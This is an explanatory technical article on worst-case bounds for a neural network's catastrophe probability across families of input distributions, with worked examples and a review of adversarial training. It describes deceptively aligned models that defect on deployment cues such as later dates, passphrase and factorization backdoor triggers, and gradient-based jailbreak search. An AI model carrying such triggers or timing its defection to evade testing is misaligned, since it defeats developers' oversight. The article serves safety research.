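# Worst-Case Bounds on a Neural Network's Catastrophe Probability over Families of Input Distributions

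## Catastrophe probability and its dependence on the input distribution

The catastrophe probability of a neural network is the chance that it produces an output that must never occur when given a randomly drawn input. It matters in AI safety because training mostly improves average performance, and a model can do very well on average while failing badly on a tiny share of inputs. The probability depends on the distribution that the inputs are drawn from, and people who use or attack a deployed model may supply inputs from a different distribution. Distributionally robust methods therefore consider a family of distributions and use the highest catastrophe probability under any of them. The family is hard to choose because it must be wide enough to cover inputs that an adversary picks on purpose, but narrow enough that a safe model still has a low worst-case probability.

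### Model, detector and catastrophic set

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, formulates the problem in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper starts with an imagined engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests an action. Let M be the model and M(x) its output on the input x. A catastrophe detector C is a computable test that returns 1 if an output counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise. For the engineering assistant, C returns 1 when the suggested action would cause large-scale harm. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never happen. Under this definition, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic.

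Now let P be a distribution over inputs, the nominal distribution. The catastrophic set A contains every input on which the detector flags the model's output, and the nominal catastrophe probability p is the weight that P puts on it:

A = {x : C(M(x)) = 1},  p = P(A).

The catastrophe probability depends heavily on the detector C. ARC concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe and that a useful model would almost never trigger. Its default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector, giving it more time than M had and letting it question M about the proposal. If that system is completely unable to recognize some harmful action, the inputs that lead to the action are left out of A, and changing the input distribution does not add them.

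The randomness in p comes only from the input. By contrast, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) holds the prompt fixed and studies the chance of a rare completion when the model samples its output token by token. The definition above can cover that case if x includes the sampler's random seed, but the seed's distribution should then be the same across the family, since users do not ordinarily choose the seed. In the examples below, M is deterministic.

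### From verification to a violation probability

When p is tiny, ordinary testing reveals very little about it. At p = 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about three billion samples for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, because (1 − 10⁻⁹)ᴺ falls to 0.05 near N = 3 × 10⁹. Low-probability estimation is the task of estimating such a p, by better sampling or from the model's internal activations. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task formally and tries it on small language models, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Interest has grown with the scale of deployment because heavy use makes a rare event eventually certain, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out. Methods are still being developed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proposes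 one that repeatedly shifts sampling toward partial texts that seem likely to end in the rare event.

The idea of grading a network by the probability of a violation predates this work. Formal verification checks whether any input in a given region violates a stated property. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) objected that finding a violation doesn't show how robust the network is, and that proving there are none often takes too much computation. The problem is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time), and the exact methods of the day did not scale to networks of practical size. They instead measured robustness as the probability that s(X) ≥ 0, where X is drawn from an input model that plays the part of P, and the property function s is zero or more exactly when an input violates the property.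 They accepted a probability in place of a proof because most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that a violation is less likely than some threshold.

Webb and colleagues checked the measure on a network with six inputs that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. The network is small enough for formal verification to settle all 500 properties in the test set, of which 172 can be violated and 328 cannot. Their sampler, which approaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones, classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations. The agreement with verification is reassuring, but the inputs were drawn uniformly from a small region of a six-dimensional space, where any violating region with nonzero volume has nonzero probability. Webb and colleagues caution that, against an explicit and effective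 adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than the prevalence of counterexamples, which may even occupy a set with probability zero under the input distribution.

### Why one distribution is not enough

Even without an adversary, p can vary widely with P for a fixed model. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, describes a model that behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind all at once. Suppose each property occurs in 2 out of 10,000 prompts. If the three are independent, p is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times as large, and if all three never occur together, p is zero. The correlation is a property of the prompts people write and may leave no trace in the model's weights, so inspecting the model may not be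 enough to determine p.

Selection can raise the catastrophe probability more than correlation does. Call an input, or a feature of inputs, a trigger if an otherwise well-behaved model turns catastrophic on it. Even if the trigger's nominal probability is arbitrarily small, a user who has the trigger and types it in is producing inputs from a different distribution Q, with Q(A) = 1. The nominal probability doesn't apply to this user because it measures how often the trigger appears among inputs chosen without regard to it. The case is realistic. ARC observes that users often jailbreak AI systems, that is, find prompts that get past the safeguards, soon after release despite developers' efforts.

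The same thing can happen without an attacker. A deceptively aligned model has aims that conflict with its developers' and behaves well in training so that it can act on those aims later. ARC classes this as a special case of distributional shift, a difference between training and deployment inputs, in which the model uses clues to tell the two apart. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) lists several clues, including a real rather than simulated environment, a longer running time, and programmers who can no longer correct what they see. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds the date. If a model misbehaves on any prompt with a date later than its training data, its catastrophe probability is close to zero on a distribution built from older text, but it is one on prompts that carry the current date a year after release.

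### The worst case over a family

Distributional robustness drops the assumption that inputs come from P. In its place stands a family of distributions U, and the robust catastrophe probability is the largest value that A receives from any member:

R(U) = sup { Q(A) : Q ∈ U }.

The supremum, "sup", is the maximum, or the value the members approach if none attains it. Adding distributions to U can raise R(U) but never lower it. If P belongs to U, then R(U) is at least p.

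The approach comes from operations research. *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (Herbert Scarf, 1958) considers how much stock a merchant should order when the mean and standard deviation of demand are known but its distribution is not. Scarf's solution is the quantity that maximizes the worst-case expected profit over all distributions with that mean and standard deviation. Later work also optimized decisions against the worst distribution in a family, and added families that contain every distribution within some distance of an estimated one. The optimization literature calls these families ambiguity sets. For catastrophe probabilities, the model is already fixed, so there is no decision to optimize. The loss is 1 on the catastrophic set A and 0 elsewhere, so the expected loss under an input distribution Q is Q(A), and the remaining problem is to find the Q in the family that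 maximizes it.

The smallest family is U = {P}, for which the robust catastrophe probability R(U) is p. The largest contains all distributions over inputs. For that family, R(U) is 1 if A has any members, because some distribution puts all its weight on one of them, and 0 if A is empty. Computing R(U) then amounts to answering the verifier's yes-or-no question of whether A has any members. When Webb and colleagues replaced verification with a violation probability, they moved from the largest family to the smallest. Robust formulations use families between these two, and many have a radius that limits how far a member of the family may lie from the nominal distribution.

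### Four example models

Four invented models let us compare families of input distributions on equal terms. We either stipulate the models' probabilities or calculate them from the prompt format, and they don't describe any real system.

Every nominal prompt has three independent parts: a passage of ordinary text, a slot of twenty tokens, and a random number. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads, and each one in the slot is drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number is uniform over the 2¹⁰²⁴ values that 1,024 bits can encode. The slot and the number would look odd in a real prompt, but they are included to suit the robust approach, for which ARC suggests testing for deceptive alignment on a distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. Without the slot and the number, two of the triggers below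 would have zero nominal probability, and a family that only reweights nominal inputs could not give those triggers any probability.

The **clean model** has no catastrophic input. Its catastrophic set is empty and p = 0.

The **accident model** fails on certain rare passages of ordinary text, regardless of what the slot and the number contain, and we stipulate that p is 10⁻⁹. The cause of failure cannot be inferred from p. An unintended defect could produce this rate, and so could a deceptive model that defects at random with a small probability, as described in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*.

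The **passphrase model** fails only when the slot holds one particular string. There are 50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings, so p ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Security researchers call such a model backdoored. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) compares backdoors to deceptive alignment because both kinds of model match a well-behaved one except on inputs that are rare in training. The paper also notes that the analogy is imperfect, since its formal definition requires the attacker's backdoor to work for a randomly chosen trigger, as the passphrase does, while a deceptive model's trigger need not be random.

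The **factorization model** fails only when the number in the prompt is a prime factor of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes from a public factoring challenge. If both primes fit in 1,024 bits, as is usual for numbers of this kind, then two of the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible numbers cause a failure, and p = 2/2¹⁰²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁰²³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The example comes from Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC. A comment under the post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes his early wording, in which even an adversary who understands the model perfectly cannot find the bad input without factoring the number. The model only has to check a proposed factor, which takes one division. The argument goes that somebody will eventually publish the factorization, and anyone can then paste the trigger into a prompt. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalizes the point to any condition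 that is easier to check than to bring about. The hardest objection to robust formulations is that a family of distributions may be unable to handle such triggers.

We set the tolerance, the highest acceptable catastrophe probability, at one in a million per prompt. We use this value only for comparison and don't recommend it, because a system that answered a billion prompts a day at that rate would produce a thousand catastrophes daily. With this tolerance, the two extreme families give the following values.

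| Model | Fails on | Worst case over U = {P} | Worst case over all distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | rare ordinary text | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Passphrase | one slot string | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 1 |
| Factorization | a prime factor of RSA-2048 | 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 1 |

A sensible test should pass the clean model and fail the passphrase and factorization models. Whether it should pass the accident model depends on how prompts are chosen. That model's catastrophe probability is within the tolerance when prompts arrive by chance, but not when someone can search for the passages that trigger a catastrophe.

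### Three complaints against a bound

Critics of worst-case bounds often call them useless, and the word covers complaints that have different remedies.

One complaint is that the bound exceeds the tolerance. Over all distributions, any model with even one catastrophic input has a worst-case catastrophe probability of 1, a million times the tolerance, and it seems likely that any model capable enough to be useful has such an input. Webb and colleagues thought it almost certainly infeasible to train even an object classifier for a self-driving car that never misclassifies. A bound of 1 is correct for a model with a catastrophic input, but it gives a developer no grounds for deploying the model. A smaller family may solve this problem, if there is good reason to believe that the real input distribution stays within it.

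A bound can also fail to discriminate between models, even when it is low. With U = {P}, all four models pass, but their order is inverted. The accident model appears the most dangerous, with a catastrophe probability about 10⁸⁵ times that of the passphrase model. Shrinking the family cannot fix this, because {P} has no smaller non-empty subset. The family has to contain different distributions. Exceeding the tolerance and failing to discriminate are independent defects. A bound of 0.01 for safe models and 0.9 for unsafe ones would exceed the tolerance but still be informative, because one could rank models by it. A bound is vacuous if it exceeds the tolerance for every useful model, or if it gives safe and unsafe models the same value.

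Even if a bound is small for safe models and large for unsafe ones, there may be no known way to compute it. Finding R(U) over all distributions means deciding whether A is empty, which is the NP-hard verification problem. Computing p for a single distribution is also hard, because p is the average of an efficiently computable function, and ARC notes that accurately estimating such an average for an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard. ARC hopes for rougher estimates that are still accurate enough to detect when a model would cause a catastrophe deliberately.

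This last difficulty doesn't appear in the worked examples because they specify the catastrophic sets, so p is known without testing. A developer has only the model and can run only a limited number of tests. If three million nominal prompts produced no catastrophe, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million. The accident model, which is the most likely of the four to fail under P, would produce no catastrophe in that test about 99.7% of the time.

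## Families limited by Kullback–Leibler and similar divergences

A family between the two extremes needs a rule for how far its members may depart from P. One common rule is to include every Q whose divergence from P is at most a chosen radius. The divergence is a single number that combines comparisons of how likely each input is under Q and under P, and the best-known choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst case over such a family depends only on the radius and the nominal catastrophe probability p, which makes it easy to compute but a poor guide to hidden triggers.

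### The divergence ball

The density ratio of an input x is Q(x)/P(x), the number of times more likely x is under Q than under P. An f-divergence applies a function f to this ratio and averages the result over P:

D(Q‖P) = Σ P(x) · f(Q(x)/P(x)).

The function f must be convex, which means that its graph never bends downward, and f(1) must be 0. If Q equals P, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. It cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, and the density ratio averages 1 under P. The ball of radius δ around P is the family

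U = {Q : D(Q‖P) ≤ δ}.

Setting f(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over inputs drawn from Q, measured in nats. For example, shifting a normal distribution by 0.45 standard deviations gives a divergence of about 0.1 nats. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence.

The density ratio is undefined for inputs with P(x) = 0, so the divergence needs a convention for them. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) states the usual one, in which an input that has probability a under Q adds a times the limit of f(t)/t as t grows to the divergence. This limit is infinite for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences, so no ball of finite radius contains a distribution that gives positive probability to an input with zero probability under P. The limit is finite for total variation, another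 f-divergence, so its balls can contain such distributions.

### From all distributions to two numbers

The largest Q(A) in the ball can be found by solving an equation in one unknown, even though the ball contains a vast number of distributions. The first step is to fix a value q and find which Q has the smallest divergence from P among those with Q(A) = q.

Within A, the density ratios have to turn a total weight of p into a total weight of q, so their average under P is q/p. By Jensen's inequality, the inputs in A contribute at least p·f(q/p) to the divergence. Outside A the average ratio is (1 − q)/(1 − p), and the contribution is at least (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)). One distribution reaches both minimums. It multiplies the probability of every input in A by q/p and the probability of every other input by (1 − q)/(1 − p), leaving relative frequencies inside A and outside A as they were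 under P. Some member of the ball therefore gives A the probability q exactly when

p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ δ.

The left side is zero at q = p and grows as q rises above p. The robust catastrophe probability is the q at which the left side reaches δ, or 1 if it never does.

Optimization researchers use the same result for chance constraints, which require the probability of some bad event to stay below a limit. According to the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), Jiang and Guan, among others, showed that imposing such a constraint on every distribution in an f-divergence ball is equivalent to imposing it on P alone with a stricter limit. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) adds that the robust problem is then almost no harder than the ordinary one, since it only requires calculating the new limit first. Anyone who can estimate p for a neural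 network can therefore get the robust value with little extra work.

### The Kullback–Leibler bound for a rare event

With f(t) = t ln t, the equation becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = δ.

For the accident model, with p = 10⁻⁹ and a radius of 0.1 nats, the bound is about 0.68%, which is 6.8 million times the nominal probability and 6,800 times the tolerance. At q = 0.0068, the first term is 0.0068 × ln(6.8 × 10⁶) = 0.0068 × 15.73 = 0.1070 and the second is about −0.0068, so their sum is 0.1002, close to the radius. We calculated these and the other figures for the example models ourselves.

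The increase is so large because the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over draws from Q. A ratio of 6.8 million has a logarithm of only 15.7, and fewer than 1% of the draws have that ratio. Reducing p by another factor of a billion, to 10⁻¹⁸, lowers the bound only from 0.68% to 0.29%.

If the bound equals the tolerance, q = 10⁻⁶, the second term is about −10⁻⁶, so ln(q/p) must be (0.1 + 10⁻⁶)/10⁻⁶ = 100,001. Dividing by ln 10 ≈ 2.3026 puts p about 43,430 orders of magnitude below q, near 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁶. The factorization model's p of 10⁻³⁰⁸ is far too large. Each random token in a passphrase divides p by 50,000, so a passphrase model would come within the tolerance at this radius if its passphrase were 9,244 tokens long, though anyone with a copy of the passphrase could still trigger the model.

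Control engineers face the same problem at much higher probabilities. In *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each of several divergences, they found the smallest ball that contained all 25 and calculated how small the nominal risk must be to keep the worst case below 1%. For the chi-square divergence, the nominal risk must be 0.03%. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a radius of 0.19, they report zero, so the design may not permit any violations. The equation above gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at that radius, which is effectively zero. They also found that, for all the f-divergences they compared, lowering the worst-case limit makes the permitted nominal risk fall faster than the limit itself.

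Extreme value statistics extrapolates beyond the data, for instance to the wind speed that a skyscraper will meet once in a thousand years. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) proved in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* that any Kullback–Leibler ball around a nominal distribution, however small, contains a distribution whose tail probability, at high enough thresholds, is at least a constant divided by the squared logarithm of the nominal tail probability. Such a tail shrinks so slowly that the worst-case expected loss can be infinite, and they call such worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting".

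### Why the logarithm gets in

Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, trace the trouble to an identity that underlies many Kullback–Leibler bounds. It implies that, for any bounded function g of the input,

E_Q[g] ≤ ln E_P[exp(g)] + D(Q‖P),

where E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P. To apply this to a catastrophe, let g equal some positive number c on A and 0 elsewhere. Then E_Q[g] = c·Q(A), and for every Q in the ball

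Q(A) ≤ [δ + ln(1 + p(eᶜ − 1))]/c.

Any positive c gives a valid bound, and a larger c reduces the δ/c term. But once eᶜ is much larger than 1/p, the logarithm grows about as fast as c and the bound rises back toward 1. Useful values of c therefore extend only to about ln(1/p), and the bound stays above roughly δ/ln(1/p). For the accident model, the best choice is c ≈ 15.7, which gives 0.68% again, so the bound is weak because of the family itself, and a better proof would not lower it.

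Atar and his co-authors conclude that the identity is "not useful" for rare events, because relative errors usually matter for such events and the identity controls an ordinary average, where errors add. Adding 0.68 percentage points barely changes a probability of 30%, but it completely changes a probability of 10⁻⁹. They replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the related Rényi divergence, which bounds the logarithm of Q(A) directly.

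The bound reaches 1 once the ball's radius is at least −ln p. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) note in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* that P restricted to A, under which every input causes the event, has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of exactly −ln p from P, so a ball of that radius contains it. This radius is 20.7 nats for the accident model, 216 for the passphrase model and 709 for the factorization model. Someone who types the passphrase into every prompt therefore has an input distribution 216 nats from P, and a ball wide enough to include it gives a bound of 1 for any model with p above about 10⁻⁹⁴.

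### The chi-square ball

The chi-square case has an exact solution. With f(t) = (t − 1)², the two terms are (q − p)²/p and (q − p)²/(1 − p), which add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting the sum equal to δ gives

q = p + √(δp(1 − p)),

as long as the result is at most 1. For the accident model at δ = 0.1, this is 10⁻⁹ + √(10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 10⁻⁵. That is ten times the tolerance, compared with 6,800 times for Kullback–Leibler. A nominal probability of about 10⁻¹¹ would bring the bound within the tolerance.

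Part of the improvement comes from using a smaller family. The Kullback–Leibler divergence never exceeds ln(1 + D), where D is the chi-square divergence, so a chi-square ball lies inside the Kullback–Leibler ball of the same radius. The chi-square ball excludes the worst distributions because the chi-square divergence squares the density ratio, which means a ratio in the millions adds a lot to the divergence even when few inputs have it.

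Because of the square root, the possible increase relative to p, √(δ(1 − p)/p), grows without limit as p shrinks. Dupuis and his co-authors obtained the same factor, √((1 − p)/p), when they used a standard inequality to bound how fast a rare event's probability changes with a model's parameters. They called the bound "rather useless" because the true relative sensitivity should be moderate.

### A radius wide enough for an attack

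Statisticians often set the radius from sampling error, so that the ball is likely to contain the distribution that produced the data. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* gives the standard formula, in which the radius is inversely proportional to the number of samples. If we record only whether each prompt is catastrophic, three million samples and 95% confidence give a Kullback–Leibler radius of 3.84/(2 × 3,000,000) ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The formula assumes that the samples came from the distribution of interest, so this radius does not account for an attacker whose prompts come from a different distribution.

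Suppose instead that we want the ball to include a distribution in which one prompt in 1,000 contains the passphrase. With q = 10⁻³ and p = 1.05 × 10⁻⁹⁴, the first term of the Kullback–Leibler equation is 10⁻³ × ln(9.5 × 10⁹⁰) = 10⁻³ × 209.5 = 0.2095, and the second is about −0.0010. The radius has to be 0.2085 nats, which is more than 300,000 times the radius from sampling error but still looks modest. The table gives each model's robust catastrophe probability at this radius and at δ = 0.1.

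| Model | Kullback–Leibler, δ = 0.1 | Kullback–Leibler, δ = 0.2085 | Chi-square, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Passphrase | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Factorization | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵ |

At the radius we chose to include the passphrase attack, the bound is 1.4% for the accident model and 0.1% for the passphrase model, so the model with the planted trigger looks fourteen times safer than the one with a random defect. In the chi-square column, the accident model fails while the passphrase and factorization models pass easily. A chi-square ball would need a radius of about 10⁸⁸ to include the passphrase attack, and at that radius the bound for the accident model is 1.

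At δ = 0.1, a model fails the Kullback–Leibler test whenever p is above 10⁻⁴³⁴³⁶, which in practice means whenever P gives any realistic probability to a catastrophic input. The test therefore effectively checks whether such an input exists, as a verifier would. A useful model would probably fail it, even though the results here seem sensible, since the clean model passes and the other three fail.

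Choosing a different f or δ does not change the order of the models. The bound depends on the catastrophic set only through p, so two models with the same p always get the same bound, whether their failures come from a defect or a planted trigger. A model with a higher p cannot get a lower bound, because enlarging A never reduces Q(A) for any Q. At a fixed radius, the robust value is therefore a nondecreasing function of p that stays at 1 once it gets there. It converts an estimate of p into a more cautious number but contains no further information about triggers.

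If P assigns zero probability to a trigger, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square bounds are zero at every finite radius. A model that misbehaves only on prompts containing a date later than any in P therefore gets the same bounds as the clean model. The example prompts avoid this problem only because we designed them with particular triggers in mind.

*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) finds a similar dependence on the nominal distribution in tail risk. In several of its examples, the worst-case tail over an f-divergence ball depends more closely on the nominal tail than it does with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. This is reasonable if the data are informative about the nominal tail, but for a secret trigger, p reflects only the trigger's length and how the tester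 built the prompts.

One response is to treat rare events separately. Caunhye and Alem (2021), in *Robust Stochastic Optimization with Rare-Event Modeling*, observed that the robust optimization literature had no specific method for modelling rare events. To plan for floods and landslides in Brazil, they used an f-divergence ball for ordinary events and set explicit limits on the probability of rare ones, based on the number of rare events in the historical record. The method requires at least one past event that the planner has classified as rare, and a trigger that nobody has used yet provides none.

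### Reweighting in adversarial training: WARDEN

Kullback–Leibler balls work better when hard cases are more common. If 1% of inputs are difficult, a ball of radius 0.1 lets their share grow to about 8%, a factor of 8, compared with a factor of 6.8 million at p = 10⁻⁹. This makes them more suitable for training, where developers want a model to learn more from its worst examples.

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*. In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to resist. Two of the methods the paper builds on, CAT and CAPO, alter the numerical vectors that represent a prompt's tokens, following the gradient toward a harmful answer. A third, MixAT, adds attacks made of text. All three normally weight attacked examples equally in the average loss. The paper's own method,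 WARDEN, instead uses the worst-case average loss over a ball of distributions around the training set. The framework allows any f-divergence, but all the experiments use Kullback–Leibler.

With L as the loss on an example, WARDEN minimizes

λδ + (λ + κ) ln(average of exp(L/(λ + κ)))

over both the model's parameters and a number λ ≥ 0. The effect is to weight each example in proportion to exp(L/(λ + κ)). A small λ concentrates the weight on the examples with the highest losses, and a large one brings it close to equal. The constant κ adds a penalty on divergence that keeps the calculation stable. In one variant the model learns λ gradually, and in another the training program solves for the best λ at every step.

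Zhang and colleagues tested four open language models with seven or eight billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. They made the requests directly, with human-written jailbreaks, and with two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The clearest gain was for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where solving for λ at each step reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% and barely changed the average score on ordinary tasks. On Zephyr-7B the same variant cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the score on 40 simple, harmless queries fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so some of the added resistance may come from the model refusing too much. MixAT had less room to improve. On Zephyr-7B its attack success rate fell from 1.25% to zero, and its score on harmless queries rose slightly. These small differences deserve caution because, with 40 requests, a single success moves the direct-request rate by 2.5 percentage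 points.

The best radius on Mistral-7B was around 0.1 nats. Larger radii made the model less robust, perhaps because training concentrated on too few examples. Zhang and colleagues chose the radius that performed best on validation data for each model, so it doesn't measure how far real attackers are from the training examples. They report attack success rates and don't claim to bound a catastrophe probability.

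Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples already observed does not guarantee robustness to very different attacks. The ball is centred on a distribution that gives probability zero to every input outside the training set, so no distribution in the ball can include an attack missing from that set. Resistance can still carry over to related attacks. CAT trains on altered vectors, not on the text strings that GCG produces, yet adding WARDEN to it reduced GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B from 32.5% to 17.5%. This would help little with the passphrase model. Unless the attack on the vectors happened to reproduce the passphrase, the model would behave well on every training example, and reweighting those examples could not reveal the failure.

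## Families with a capped density ratio, and attackers with a limited search budget

The worst distributions in a Kullback–Leibler ball can make catastrophic inputs millions of times more likely than they are under P. Another family prevents this by capping the density ratio. Its worst-case catastrophe probability is proportional to p, so a sufficiently rare failure stays rare. The cap can be interpreted as the number of prompts an attacker can try, but only if the attacker tries prompts at random. An attacker who searches more cleverly, or who already has the trigger, can exceed any cap small enough to be useful.

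### The worst case under a cap

For a number K of at least 1, the family is

U = {Q : Q(x) ≤ K · P(x) for every input x}.

At K = 1 its only member is P. In general, the robust catastrophe probability is

R(U) = min(1, Kp).

No member of the family can give the catastrophic set A a probability above min(1, Kp), because summing the cap over A gives Q(A) ≤ K · P(A) = Kp, and no probability exceeds 1. Some member always reaches this bound. If Kp is at most 1, let Q multiply the probability of every input in A by K and of every other input by (1 − Kp)/(1 − p). The total is Kp + (1 − Kp) = 1, and the second factor is at most 1, so Q satisfies the cap and Q(A) = Kp. If Kp is above 1, let Q be P conditioned on A. Its density ratio on A is 1/p, which is below K, and Q(A) = 1.

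With a cap of 1,000, the accident model's bound is 1,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁶, which equals the tolerance. A cap of e^δ gives a family inside the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius δ, because the average log density ratio cannot exceed the maximum. At δ = 0.1, the cap is 1.105 and the accident model's bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.68% for the ball.

### Attackers who draw N prompts and keep the worst

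Suppose an attacker draws N prompts from P, runs the model on each, and submits one that causes a catastrophe, if any does. The attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most Np. The submitted prompt can fall in a set B only if at least one of the N draws does, which has probability at most N · P(B). The attacker's input distribution therefore belongs to the family with K = N.

The cap also doesn't overstate this attacker's chance of success by much. The success probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is always at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of min(1, Np). A developer who computes the bound at K = 1,000 gets roughly the risk posed by someone who tries a thousand random prompts and uses the worst.

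Conversely, an attacker can imitate any member Q of the family by drawing repeatedly from P. The attacker keeps each draw x with probability Q(x)/(K · P(x)), which the cap ensures is at most 1, and discards it otherwise. The attacker keeps 1/K of the draws on average, and the kept draws follow Q exactly. One sample from Q therefore takes K draws from P on average. At K = 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,000 × ln 1,000 ≈ 6,900 draws for a 99.9% chance of keeping at least one.

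This family also appears in smoothed analysis, which tries to explain why some algorithms work well in practice despite poor worst-case performance. The standard example is the simplex method for linear programming, which runs quickly on real problems but takes exponential time on certain contrived ones. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, call a distribution σ-smooth if it gives no set more than 1/σ times the set's probability under the uniform distribution. This is the capped family with K = 1/σ and a uniform P. They say that any interesting result requires a limit of this kind, which stops the adversary from putting most of its probability near one worst-case input.

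Their adversary is adaptive, choosing each input distribution after seeing the earlier inputs and the algorithm's decisions, much as a user might revise prompts after reading a model's replies. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that adaptivity helps it less than one might expect. They match the adversary's inputs with a pool of independent uniform draws, about 1/σ per step up to logarithmic factors, so that with high probability the pool contains every input the adversary produces. Whatever happened earlier, the next prompt is catastrophic with probability at most Kp, so the chance of any catastrophe in T prompts is at most TKp.

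Two features of their setting carry over less well. Their guarantee for online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time, worsens only with the logarithm of 1/σ, so even a huge cap weakens it only to a limited extent. A catastrophe bound is proportional to K, so the size of the cap matters much more. The original form of smoothed analysis also had a physical justification, because the input an adversary picks is then perturbed slightly, for instance by measurement error. Nothing comparable perturbs a prompt before it reaches the model, so a cap on prompts has to be justified by the attacker's limited budget, and that argument assumes the attacker draws prompts blindly.

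### Attackers who follow gradients

An attacker with access to a model's weights can use gradients to estimate how replacing a token in the prompt would change the score of a desired output, and can then improve the prompt step by step. The success of this search depends on whether the gradients reflect partial progress, and may depend little on p.

Suppose a variant of the passphrase model computes an internal score that rises with each slot token that matches the passphrase, and an attacker can read this score. The attacker can find the whole passphrase in at most a million trials by testing up to 50,000 tokens at each of the 20 positions. A million random draws would succeed with probability 10⁶ × 1.0 × 10⁻⁹⁴ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁸⁸. If the attacker then submits the passphrase every time, the density ratio is 1/p ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³, so the cap needed to include this attacker is about 10⁸⁸ times the number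 of trials.

Other designs give no partial credit for near misses. For example, a model could compare a cryptographic hash of the slot with a stored value, so that a nearly correct passphrase looks the same as any other wrong string. The factorization model presumably gives no partial credit either. But these designs hinder only an attacker who has to search. The person who planted the passphrase needs just one prompt, and for that person the cap must again be 1/p.

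Attack experiments can put a lower limit on K. If an attacker reaches a set of nominal probability p with success rate s, then s ≤ Kp, so K is at least s/p. Suppose an attacker makes 65,536 model calls and hits an event of nominal probability 10⁻⁹ half the time. To include this attack, the family needs a K of at least 5 × 10⁸, more than 7,000 times the number of calls. The budget and the probability in this example come from a benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton adapted the jailbreak method GCG, which swaps prompt tokens according to the gradient, to estimate probabilities. It did clearly better than blind sampling with the same number of calls.

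### Rényi divergence, between the two families

A cap treats one excessive density ratio as a violation, however improbable the input. The Kullback–Leibler divergence barely registers it. The Rényi divergence, which Atar and his co-authors proposed for rare events, covers the range between. For an order α greater than 1 it is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x))^α.

Raising the density ratio to the power α gives large ratios more weight. As α falls to 1, the divergence normally approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α grows without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio, and a ball of radius D becomes the capped family with K = e^D.

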